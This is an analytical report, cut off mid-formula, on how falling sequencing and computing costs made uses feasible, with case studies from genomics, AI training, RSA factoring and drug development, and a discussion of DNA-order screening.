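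Borrowing can't sustain the present growth rate of AI capital spending for long, because AI would soon take up too much of the world's investment. The world produces about $120 trillion of goods and services a year and invests roughly a quarter of that. Suppose AI capital spending starts at $1 trillion and grows by 70% a year, while the world economy grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. AI would then take up that entire quarter in about seven years, so its growth would have to slow long before then.

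There is some evidence for the common reply that revenue grows along with spending, so the investment pays for itself. AI developers rent much of their computing from the large cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, much faster than the cloud companies' capital spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. However, the developers have paid for part of this with money from investors, so not all of it is evidence that customers will pay enough for AI.

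A simple calculation shows how much revenue the reply requires. It assumes that equipment earns the same amount of cash each year for five years, starting the year after purchase, and that this cash has to pay for all new equipment. If spending grows by 70% a year, the past five years' purchases total only 1.33 times this year's, so each dollar invested must return 75 cents a year, or $3.77 over five years. At 20% growth, 33 cents a year is enough. Fast growth is hard to finance from revenue because most of the equipment is always new and has had little time to earn anything.

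So far, revenue has not kept up. The investment firm Apollo (2026) reported in July that analysts had raised their forecasts of the cloud companies' operating cash flow for the next five years, but had raised their forecasts of capital spending by more, so they now expected less cash to be left over. Cash flow could still catch up, since many of the chips bought in 2026 have yet to generate any revenue. Epoch AI's trend lines do not account for this.

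Even if revenue catches up, it has to come from customers whose incomes grow with the economy. It can justify much more AI spending than today's, but it can't support spending growth of 70% a year indefinitely unless AI makes the whole economy grow far faster. If spending eventually grows by only 5% a year and price-performance still improves by 49% a year, the computing power of newly sold chips will double about every 19 months instead of every nine. Projecting the growth of AI computing therefore requires a separate forecast for spending, which a learning curve for chips doesn't provide.

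## Case histories of applications that falling costs made feasible

A use of DNA sequencing or computing becomes feasible when it is worth more than it costs:

V > n · c + F

A use becomes feasible when the cost of each unit, c, falls below a break-even price of (V − F) / n, where V is the value of the use to whoever pays for it, F is all other costs, such as staff and software, and n is the number of units it needs. If a study is worth $50 million to its funder, needs 1,000 genomes and has $10 million in other costs, it becomes feasible at $40,000 per genome. If the researchers can manage with 250 genomes, it becomes feasible at $160,000 per genome.

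A steady fall in cost can suddenly make many uses feasible if their break-even prices are similar. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical uses with a typical break-even price of $1,000. About two thirds of the break-even prices lie between $500 and $2,000 in the middle column, and between about $60 and $16,000 in the last column.

| Unit cost | Feasible uses, similar break-even prices | Feasible uses, widely spread prices |
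|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | 0 | 159 |
| $8,000 | 1 | 227 |
| $4,000 | 23 | 309 |
| $2,000 | 159 | 401 |
| $1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| $500 | 841 | 599 |
| $250 | 977 | 691 |
| $125 | 999 | 773 |

The cost halves at every step. In the middle column, the first two halvings add almost no uses, while the three from $4,000 to $500 add more than 800. Someone who tracked only the number of uses might conclude that the technology had suddenly improved and then stalled.

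V has to be measured against the next best option. A $500 genome isn't worth buying if a $50 test gives the doctor the same answer. If F alone is larger than V, the application isn't feasible at any unit cost.

### Sequencing projects, price by price

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand worked on NHGRI's sequencing programmes from the late 1990s. Their chapter, *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, relates the large projects of the period to the price of a genome at the time. In most of these projects, researchers started before they could afford the obvious design, so they found a way to use less sequencing.

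The International HapMap Project, which began in 2002, looked for common differences between people's genomes. It sampled more than 250 people when sequencing one genome cost $10 million to $100 million, so sequencing all their genomes in full would have cost at least $2.5 billion. Researchers instead sequenced selected stretches of DNA to find places where people differ, then used a cheaper test to check only those places in a larger group.

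The project found that neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together in blocks, so one variant often predicts the others nearby. Researchers could therefore survey a genome without reading most of it. Chips based on such data still compete with sequencing. They now check almost two million positions for about $50 per person, and studies using them have linked more than 70,000 variants to diseases and other traits.

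Biologists who wanted to compare species saved money by choosing small genomes. In 2001 NHGRI expected to pay about $5 million to sequence a second species of fruit fly, whose genome is roughly a twentieth the size of most vertebrates'. The centres at first sequenced many mammals at only 2x coverage, which was enough for some comparisons, and added more data when prices dropped. NHGRI eventually supported more than 250 such projects.

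The 1000 Genomes Project started in 2008, when sequencing a genome cost $250,000 to $500,000, so sequencing a thousand people at 30x coverage would have cost $250 million to $500 million. The project therefore tested coverage of about 7x, which needs less than a quarter as much sequencing. Coverage this low misses some variants in each person, but a common variant will usually be detected in another carrier. The project also sequenced exomes, the parts of the genome that code for proteins, plus their immediate surroundings. These regions make up less than 5% of the genome but cost about a third as much to sequence as the whole, partly because laboratories must first separate them from the rest.

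Cancer research needs more sequencing per person because researchers compare each tumour with the same patient's healthy tissue. The Cancer Genome Atlas officially began at the end of 2005 but did not produce much sequence until almost two years later. It first sequenced selected genes, then exomes, which at the time cost at most a fifth as much as whole genomes. By NHGRI's figures, a genome cost $342,502 in October 2008 and $70,333 a year later, so a project that waited that year could sequence almost five times as many genomes for the same money.

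The atlas helped researchers identify nearly 300 genes that drive cancers. The new machines also read each stretch of DNA so many times that researchers could detect mutations present in only some of a tumour's cells and follow how the tumour changed. Sequencing tumours has since become more routine in treatment, because the mutations can indicate which drugs are likely to work.

The number of people a study of inherited disease must sequence depends on how many genes are involved. Researchers can trace a single-gene disease by sequencing the exomes of a handful of patients and relatives, since nearly everyone with the disease carries a damaging variant and hardly any healthy relative does. They first showed this in 2010, when a whole genome cost about $30,000. Common conditions such as type 2 diabetes involve dozens to hundreds of genes, most with weak effects, so finding them takes very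 large samples. Two programmes at the US National Institutes of Health aim to sequence 300,000 genomes and 250,000 exomes between them. The genomes alone would cost $300 million at $1,000 each, compared with $9 billion at the 2010 price.

Besides lower prices, almost all of these projects needed the first human genome as a reference, and hospitals had little use for a patient's sequence until studies had linked variants to diseases. Cheaper data can also be worse. By 2004 capillary machines could detect large rearrangements of DNA, but at a prohibitive cost. The machines that replaced them produced far cheaper short reads, which often could not detect such rearrangements at all, so this use became feasible only when long reads became affordable.

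Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand chose prominent examples in which the link between cost and science is easy to see. We cannot tell from these examples how many other projects remained infeasible for reasons other than cost. But researchers repeatedly switched from sequencing selected regions to exomes to whole genomes as each became affordable, which is hard to explain without falling prices.

### Sequencing in hospitals and public health

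Prenatal blood tests became feasible unusually early because they only need to count DNA fragments rather than read a genome. During pregnancy, some of the DNA fragments in a woman's blood come from the placenta. A fetus with Down's syndrome has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two, so if 4% of the fragments come from the placenta, the blood contains about 2% more DNA from chromosome 21 than usual.

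Detecting such a small excess requires counting many fragments. The random error in a count of k fragments is about √k, so for a 2% excess to be five times the random error, k must be (5 / 0.02)², or 62,500. Chromosome 21 supplies about 1.3% of all fragments, so the laboratory must read nearly five million fragments in total.

On capillary machines, each reading of about 550 letters cost roughly 22 cents in October 2007, so five million would have cost over $1 million. Newer machines could identify a fragment from about 36 letters. Five million of these shorter readings total 180 million letters, which cost about $2,700 in April 2008 and $15 in October 2011, by this report's calculation from NHGRI's figures. Companies began selling the tests in 2011.

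In 2015, Mary Norton and colleagues published a trial comparing a prenatal blood test with standard screening for Down's syndrome in nearly 16,000 women. The blood test found all 38 cases and raised 9 false alarms, while standard screening found 30 cases and raised 854. A positive result usually leads to an invasive test to confirm it, so much of the blood test's value comes from raising fewer false alarms.

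UK Biobank, a long-term health study of half a million British volunteers, first studied their DNA with chips and exome sequencing. It later sequenced their whole genomes, and in 2025 its researchers reported finding more than 40 times as many variants in 490,640 people as exome sequencing had. Most of the extra variants lie outside genes, where their effects are hard to interpret, so they have added much less to medical knowledge than their number suggests.

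Newborn sequencing is still being tested in large trials. Standard screening mostly measures chemicals in a drop of blood and covers a few dozen diseases. The GUARDIAN study in New York sequenced babies' genomes to look for treatable genetic conditions. Of the first 4,000 babies, 3.7% screened positive, and doctors confirmed a diagnosis in about 3% of the 4,000. Most of those had G6PD deficiency, an enzyme disorder that causes trouble mainly after certain foods, drugs or infections. Excluding G6PD deficiency, the confirmed rate was about 0.7%. At $200 per genome, reagents would come to about $29,000 for each of these other diagnoses, before staff, interpretation and follow-up tests. In England, the Generation Study set out to screen 100,000 newborns for more than 200 conditions.

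Reading DNA is now a very small part of the cost of tracking infectious disease. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, compared with about 3 billion in a human genome. Reading it a thousand times would cost 18 cents at NHGRI's 2022 price per megabase. Collecting samples, preparing them and paying staff costs far more. Laboratories have shared more than 15 million genomes of the virus through the GISAID database. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa used sequencing to identify the Omicron variant about two weeks after the first known samples were collected, which gave other countries time to prepare before it spread widely.

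### Neural networks on gaming hardware

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest to label photographs. The network's five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained it for five to six days on two NVIDIA gaming graphics cards that cost roughly $500 each.

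The basic method and the idea of using it on images both dated from the 1980s. By 2012 researchers also had 1.2 million labelled photographs and several tricks that made large networks easier to train. Krizhevsky wrote software that ran the calculations efficiently on GPUs, whose price had fallen because millions of people bought them to play games. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed, and since the result needed all of them, dividing the credit may not be meaningful.

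The shares are easier to estimate for later years because researchers kept training new networks to the same accuracy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the number of operations needed to match the 2012 network fell by 97.7%, or about 44-fold, by 2019. If hardware price-performance doubled every two years, it rose 11-fold over those seven years. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms therefore account for about 60% of the fall in cost.

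The cost of training a more accurate network fell even faster. Reaching 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold drop in four years. Hardware whose price-performance doubles every two years would account for only a fourfold drop.

### The cost of reproducing GPT-2

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 provides a similar record for text. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has repeatedly trained models about as capable as GPT-2. He estimates that OpenAI's original training run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week at $8 an hour each, for a total of $43,000.

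| Date | Hardware | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 H100 | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100 | 12 hours | $288 |
| 29 January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 8 H100 | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 H100 | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The 2024 figures come from Karpathy's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), the October 2025 figures from Willison's *nanochat*, and the January 2026 figures from Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*. The project page of *nanochat*, Karpathy's training software, lists the 4 March record, and RepoPilot gives the time for 14 March. The costs for October 2025 and 14 March assume $24 an hour for the eight GPUs.

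Karpathy credits the fall in cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates the shares for the fall from 2019 to 2024. It starts from a cost of $50,000 and attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to needing fewer operations, mainly because of better data and better use of it. Dividing $50,000 by 30 gives $1,667, about 2.5 times the actual $672 (the post gives 2.25). The remaining gap may come from software that keeps the chips busier, or from error, since the inputs could be off by a factor of four, according to the post.

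The hardware estimate is probably too high because it uses a peak speed for the H100 of 1,979 trillion operations a second. For 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA's chip reaches that speed only when half the entries in a table are zeros it can skip, and people don't normally train language models that way. Without skipping zeros, the peak speed is half as high, which reduces the hardware gain to about 5.5-fold and leaves about 4.5-fold unexplained.

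The period since 2024 is clearer because the hardware stayed the same. The price of eight H100s fell only by a factor of 1.2, from $28 an hour in July 2024 to $24 in early 2026, while the training time fell 12-fold by 4 March. Over the two periods combined, cheaper hardware accounts for 27 to 36% of the total fall on a logarithmic scale, by this report's calculation, and software, algorithms and data account for the rest. The record of 4 March came from switching to another set of training texts, which alone cut the time by 27%.

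These comparisons have some weaknesses. The 2024 run matched GPT-2 on one test of common sense, and the later runs matched it on an average of 22 tests. Some of the newer training texts may also happen to suit the tests. Each figure covers one successful run, so it leaves out OpenAI's work to find out that such a model was worth building and the seven years of other people's discoveries that Karpathy drew on.

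At $48, students can train a GPT-2-class language model from scratch. Researchers can test an idea on a smaller version in about five minutes, for around $2, and some of those ideas also work on much larger models. GPT-2 itself is no longer a useful product. Karpathy compares talking to a model of this class to talking to a kindergartener.

### Factoring numbers on idle GPUs

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can find the two large prime numbers whose product is in the public key. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number sixteen days later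 with the help of the company's AI model Claude. Weis (2026) published the two primes in *RSA-896*.

The fastest known method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, first searches for a huge number of arithmetic relations and then combines them to find the primes. The search splits into small independent jobs, so it can run on scattered machines whenever they have nothing else to do. For a number N, the total work grows roughly as

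exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes almost 7 times as much work as an 829-bit one. Compared with the 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit number takes 30 times as much work, and a 2,048-bit number, the size most websites and programs with RSA keys use, takes about 35 billion times as much. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same estimate for 2,048 bits.

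*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A Japanese summary of Weis's account, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), adds that the computation used up to 2,048 GPUs at low priority, in gaps between their regular jobs. Renting that much computing at $3 per GPU-hour would have cost about $790,000. For a company using its own idle GPUs, the extra cost is mainly electricity, about $21,000 if each GPU and its cooling draw 1 kilowatt and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A use of this size worth $100,000 would therefore be feasible only on idle GPUs the company already owned.

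The record depended on both hardware and software. Weis did not have a faster algorithm, and data-centre GPUs had been common for years, but no version of the factoring software could run on them until Claude adapted an existing open-source program. According to a comment on Cook's site, factoring a 795-bit number in 2019 took about 900 core-years on ordinary processors. The formula implies that an 896-bit number would have taken about 16,000 core-years the same way, so each GPU did the work of roughly 540 processor cores.

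In the threshold model, cheap computing lowered c, and the AI lowered F by doing programming that few specialists had found worth their time. Such a one-off saving can make old hardware useful without a change in its price. Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to the many organisations with large numbers of GPUs, but his result does not put 2,048-bit keys at risk. With the same algorithm, the cost of computing would have to halve 35 times before a 2,048-bit key was as cheap to factor as the September number.

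### Models trained on DNA and protein sequences

Models of proteins and genomes use both cheap sequencing and cheap computing. Genes contain the instructions for proteins, so sequencing an organism's DNA also reveals the makeup of its proteins, usually without anyone studying the proteins directly. A protein's function depends on the shape it folds into, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months.

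Large collections of sequences contain indirect evidence about protein shape. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too. When the same two positions change together across thousands of related species, they are probably in contact. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, relies on these patterns and on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured.

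Computing was not the main obstacle for this kind of model. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training an early version of AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took. One H100 GPU running at 40% of its ordinary peak speed would finish in 70 hours, at a cost of about $210. The protein sequences and measured shapes cost far more, but public databases had already collected them for other purposes, so the developers did not have to pay for them.

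Genome models need a lot of DNA data and a lot of computing. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter of DNA. Its training data contained about 9 trillion letters from all the main branches of life. Reading that much distinct DNA at 6x coverage would have cost almost $300 billion at NHGRI's September 2001 price. Reading it at 30x would cost about $1.6 million at the May 2022 price. The real cost lies between the two, because laboratories gathered the data over many years. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. By the common rule of six operations per parameter for each letter, training it took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost between $4 million and $5 million at the speed and rental price used earlier.

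Such models can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, because harmful mutations are rare in the genomes of surviving organisms. They can also propose new sequences, which laboratories then have to make and test. In 2025, researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, in the hope of treating antibiotic-resistant infections. They made about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. With a success rate this low, cheap synthesis matters as much as the model. Each genome has about 5,400 bases, so the DNA alone would have cost about $6.5 million at the 2003 price of $4 per base for synthetic genes, compared with about $110,000 at the 7 cents per base that one supplier has recently advertised.

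### Wider access and a higher frontier

A fall in the cost of computing can help newcomers catch up, and it can also help the leaders move further ahead. Pilz and colleagues describe these as two effects. Under the access effect, more people can afford a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, everyone gets better performance for the same money. They adapted the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to the amount of data a model needs. Their model is a chain of two functions:

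p = f_a( f_h(i) )

Here i is the money invested in training, f_h converts it into computing operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance p. Better hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

Suppose training an AI model with a certain ability costs $100 million today, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. A company with $100 million can train the model now, one with $1 million can train it in four years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 can train it in eight. By then, the first company's unchanged budget buys 10,000 times as much effective computing as the ability requires, so that company has probably discovered newer abilities that the others can't yet afford.

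The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them. In contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, however, a slightly better model may win most of the reward even when performance is close to a ceiling.

Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to pull further ahead than the simple model implies, because these developers also raise their budgets and keep their best algorithms secret. The computing to train GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Meanwhile, another company, Mosaic, said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original cost.

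The prices Gundlach and colleagues collected for running models, rather than training them, are consistent with this pattern. On a science test in November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and medium prices were open-weight. Closed models, which only their owners can run, had most of the lowest error rates.

However, people can use a model without training it, either by paying for access to a company's model or by downloading an open-weight one. In the example above, the hobbyist would wait eight years to train a model with the ability, but could have the ability the same day if the leading company released its model. The company's decision then matters far more than the falling cost of training. A company that sells access can still block harmful requests or withdraw the service, but it can't recall a model that others have downloaded.

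### Misuse and the screening of DNA orders

Lower costs also put harmful uses within reach of more people. The threshold model applies to people who want to cause harm as well as to hospitals, but society wants F to stay high for harmful uses. For biological weapons, F includes skills, materials and laboratory work that cheap sequencing and computing don't supply. AI models that give expert help could lower that barrier, and cheap synthetic DNA reduces the expense.

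Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to encounter most of the dangerous abilities first, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare before the abilities spread. In computer security, developers can use their best models during that time to find and fix weaknesses. Biology may favour the attacker, since even an excellent model may not quickly find a cure for something a weaker model helped to make. Specialised biological models are also a problem for rules based on the amount of computing used in training, because some need very little. The developers of Evo 2 tried to limit the danger by training it without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

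Companies that make synthetic DNA are another point of control, since most people who want a gene have to order it from one of them. Many of them check who the customer is and compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. If a sequence matches, an expert decides whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

AI has made it harder to detect dangerous sequences by comparing them with known ones. Protein-design models can generate sequences that differ greatly from a known toxin but might still work like it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and several screening organisations reported that existing software missed many of these redesigned sequences. They improved the software before publishing, and it then caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to be harmful. Nobody made the proteins, so the researchers could only predict which ones would work.

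Screening was voluntary at first, and governments have been slow to require it. In 2024 the United States adopted rules under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory.

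Falling prices make voluntary screening of DNA orders harder to sustain. If one order in a hundred needs an hour of an expert's time at $60, screening adds an average of 60 cents per order. That would have been negligible when a 1,000-letter gene cost $4,000, but it is 3% of the price at $20. A supplier that skips the check can undercut its competitors, and also attracts the customers they would turn away. A legal requirement for every supplier would remove that advantage within the countries that adopt it. The requirement would also have to cover machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves, because their users don't need to order from a supplier.

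## Where cheaper inputs did not make the result cheaper

Cheaper sequencing and computing lower the unit cost c in the threshold model, but they leave the other costs, F, where they were. If an input makes up a share s of a product's cost and becomes k times cheaper, the new cost as a fraction of the old one is

1 − s + s/k

If sequencing makes up 20% of the cost of a medical test, making it free would cut the test's cost by 20%, and each halving of the sequencing price saves half as much as the previous one. The table compares two hypothetical tests that each cost $1,000 at first.

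| Price of sequencing | Test with a 20% share | Test with an 80% share |
|---|---|---|
| Original price | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One half | $900 | $600 |
| One quarter | $850 | $400 |
| One eighth | $825 | $300 |
| One sixteenth | $813 | $250 |
| Free | $800 | $200 |

After four halvings, sequencing accounts for $50 of the second test's $250 cost, or 20%. Even a test whose cost is mostly sequencing at first therefore ends up like the first one. Computer engineers call the same formula Amdahl's law, which gives how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

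### What a hospital pays for a genome

Several health services have published costings that include the analysis and patient care missing from the NHGRI series. *Continuing the sequence?* (Abbott, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) costed genome sequencing for Scottish patients with undiagnosed rare diseases. Laboratories usually sequence a trio, meaning the patient and both parents, because the parents' DNA helps to rule out harmless variants. The total cost was £6,625 per trio in 2018 prices, and this table breaks it down by type of work.

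| Work | Cost per trio | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting patients, consent and records | £287 | 4% |
| Handling samples and extracting DNA | £226 | 3% |
| Sequencing | £3,060 | 46% |
| Data analysis and storage | £2,224 | 34% |
| Interpreting and confirming variants | £670 | 10% |
| Explaining the result to the family | £158 | 2% |

Even if sequencing had been free, the other costs would have come to £3,565. Computing was expensive partly because the project analysing the data was still building its systems.

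A later Scottish study, *Should Scotland provide genome-wide sequencing for the diagnosis of rare developmental disorders?* (Abbott, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), compared genomes with exomes and calculated how cheap a trio genome would have to be to break even. Using exomes after basic genetic tests cost £1,402 per family and diagnosed 42% of the children, while using genomes from the start diagnosed 46%. Scotland's past spending implied that it would pay about £8,600 per diagnosis, so four extra diagnoses per hundred families were worth only about £345 per family. The break-even price of a trio genome was £1,753, but actual costs were £3,781 to £5,576. Even if sequencing had been free, the rest of the 2018 bill would have been twice the break-even price.

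Sequencing made up a much larger share of the cost at an Oxford hospital laboratory. Schwarze, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *The complete costs of genome sequencing*, estimated the cost of a trio there at £7,050 in 2016 prices, with 79% of the cost before overheads arising at the sequencing stage. They calculated that if the laboratory handled five times as many samples and its consumables fell from £1,341 to £33 per genome, the full cost would drop from £2,350 to £447 per genome. The total would fall only fivefold, even with a 40-fold fall in the price of consumables.

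Analysis in routine testing has turned out far cheaper than the geneticist Elaine Mardis suggested in 2010, when she said a $1,000 genome might need a $100,000 analysis. Scientists at the Oxford laboratory spent almost 12 hours on each trio's data, at a cost of £313. Searching beyond the genes already linked to a patient's condition added about £540.

Cancer genomes need much more data than standard ones. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* (Altbürger, Menzel and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of a German service that reads each tumour at 100x and the patient's blood at 30x, and also sequences the tumour's RNA. Hospitals preserve tumour samples in ways that damage DNA, and only 44% of the letters read counted towards coverage. By this report's calculation, each patient's DNA therefore takes about 975 gigabases of sequencing,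 almost 11 times as much as a standard genome. The flow cell alone costs €2,060 per patient.

Including spare equipment and cover for absent staff, the total is €7,611 per patient in a laboratory with 300 patients a year and €3,860 in one with 2,000. The flow cell accounts for 27% of the total in the smaller laboratory and 53% in the larger one. Altbürger and colleagues see cheaper consumables as the most promising way to cut costs, but these would cut a larger share of the larger laboratory's costs. The smaller laboratory would save €3,751 per patient by growing to 2,000 patients a year, almost twice what it would save if flow cells were free. The totals exclude overheads, obtaining consent and the meetings at which doctors choose a treatment.

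*The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing* (McElwee, Sansom and colleagues, 2026), a review of 130 studies, shows that new machines can still lower clinical costs quickly. In France, the cost of an exome for cancer care fell by 58% between 2015 and 2018 after a change of sequencer. But in a Canadian study, larger volumes were forecast to lower the cost of trio genomes for children with heart conditions by only 6% over five years.

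### Fewer new drugs per billion dollars

Drugs became far more expensive to develop even as the inputs to drug development became cheaper. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted dollar of industry research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. They called this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

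Over part of the same period, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. The cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing improved even faster.

These gains helped so little because the work they made cheaper is a small share of the cost of developing a drug. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimated that companies spent $1.4 billion per approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed, and that 31% of this was spent before testing in people. If that early work became free, the saving would offset less than five years of the cost growth described by Eroom's law. But the small share doesn't explain why the total cost rose, so something else must have become harder or more expensive.

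Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good older drugs that are now cheap. Regulators tighten their rules after each safety disaster and seldom loosen them. Companies that had made large profits added staff and projects too freely. The industry also overestimated what it could gain by screening huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, and moved away from older methods that tested fewer molecules in animals and patients.

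Scannell has since put more weight on the first and last of these. He notes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that cheap generic drugs grew from a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90%. The success of earlier drugs therefore drives companies out of the diseases they understand and into others, such as Alzheimer's disease and advanced cancers, for which animal and laboratory tests are poor predictors of what will happen in patients.

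A poor test can cancel out much of the benefit of cheap screening. Suppose a company tests many molecules and gives patients the one with the best result. The table shows how much better the chosen molecule is expected to be than the average one, in standard deviations of the true effect. It was calculated for this report and assumes that test results and true effects both follow a bell curve.

| Molecules tested | Correlation with effect in patients: 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
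|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.30 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| 100,000 | 2.19 | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 1.95 | 1.46 |

If the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.4, testing ten times as many molecules doesn't make up for it. If it drops to 0.3, even testing a thousand times as many isn't enough. Nobody has measured how far such correlations have fallen across the industry, so the table shows only that this explanation is possible.

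### A partial recovery

The decline in new drugs per billion dollars stopped around 2010, and *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reports a modest rise after that. Yearly approvals had long been between 20 and 30 and have since roughly doubled. Cheap sequencing probably contributed, because it lets researchers match a drug to patients who share a genetic fault. Many of these patients have rare diseases with a single genetic cause, which are easier to reproduce in a laboratory. Each new drug therefore has fewer eligible patients than before, so a count of approvals overstates the recovery.

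Sources disagree on whether the recovery has lasted. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports that Scannell has recently shown that the decline is continuing. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers the 200 largest drug companies from 2012 to 2023, finds some stabilisation but puts the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion.

Financial returns on pharmaceutical research have improved, mostly because of new obesity and diabetes drugs. According to Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, the return on research spending rose from 4.3% in 2023 to 7.0% in 2025. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP boom* calculates that without these drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%, down from 3.8% the year before. These returns depend on sales forecasts, and a few very profitable drugs can raise them without making research more efficient.

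Figures for early research look worse. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that the number of drugs entering development fell by 32% over five years while research spending rose by 45%, so spending per new entry more than doubled. Companies may have become more selective, in which case fewer drugs would fail later. L.E.K. Consulting blames the long decline largely on trials that have become larger and more complex, partly to satisfy regulators.

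### More researchers for each doubling

Computer chips did become cheaper, but the research behind each improvement did not. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define

research productivity = growth rate of output / research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort as R&D spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers rose about 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip grew at a constant rate, doubling about every two years. Research productivity, which is that growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell by a factor of about 18, halving about every ten years.

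The same method gives a slower decline for new drugs than Eroom's law does, with a halving about every 20 years between 1970 and 2015. This is partly because wages rose faster than prices in general, so dividing by wages makes the growth in effort look smaller.

Critics can object to measuring output as a growth rate. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. Per unit of effort, researchers in 2014 were therefore adding about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as researchers in 1971. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because economists measure growth that way and want to know whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain it. Their result answers that question, but it doesn't mean that researchers achieve less than they used to.

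Transistor counts also miss much of what the research paid for, such as the specialised circuits in AI chips. Rival companies duplicate one another's work, so doubling the number of researchers may not double the useful research. If it yields only 68% more, an 18-fold rise in effort counts as a 9-fold rise, which is still large. Finally, chip companies may have spent more because their sales were growing, and Moore's law might have continued with somewhat less spending.

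### Can AI remove the bottlenecks in biology?

If AI could do the work of researchers cheaply, falling research productivity would matter less. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei imagines an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to run them. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing with CRISPR, drive most progress, and that scientists could often have made them years earlier. Millions of capable AI researchers would find more of them. He expects a roughly tenfold acceleration rather than a much larger one, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and one experiment often has to wait for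 another.

Amdahl's law shows what a tenfold acceleration would require. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four of them before trials in people. If AI made those four years ten times shorter, the total would fall to 6.4 years, a speed-up of only 1.6. Amodei's answer is that trials are slow mainly because most drugs work only slightly. In a standard trial that compares two averages, the number of patients needed in each group is about

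15.7 / d²

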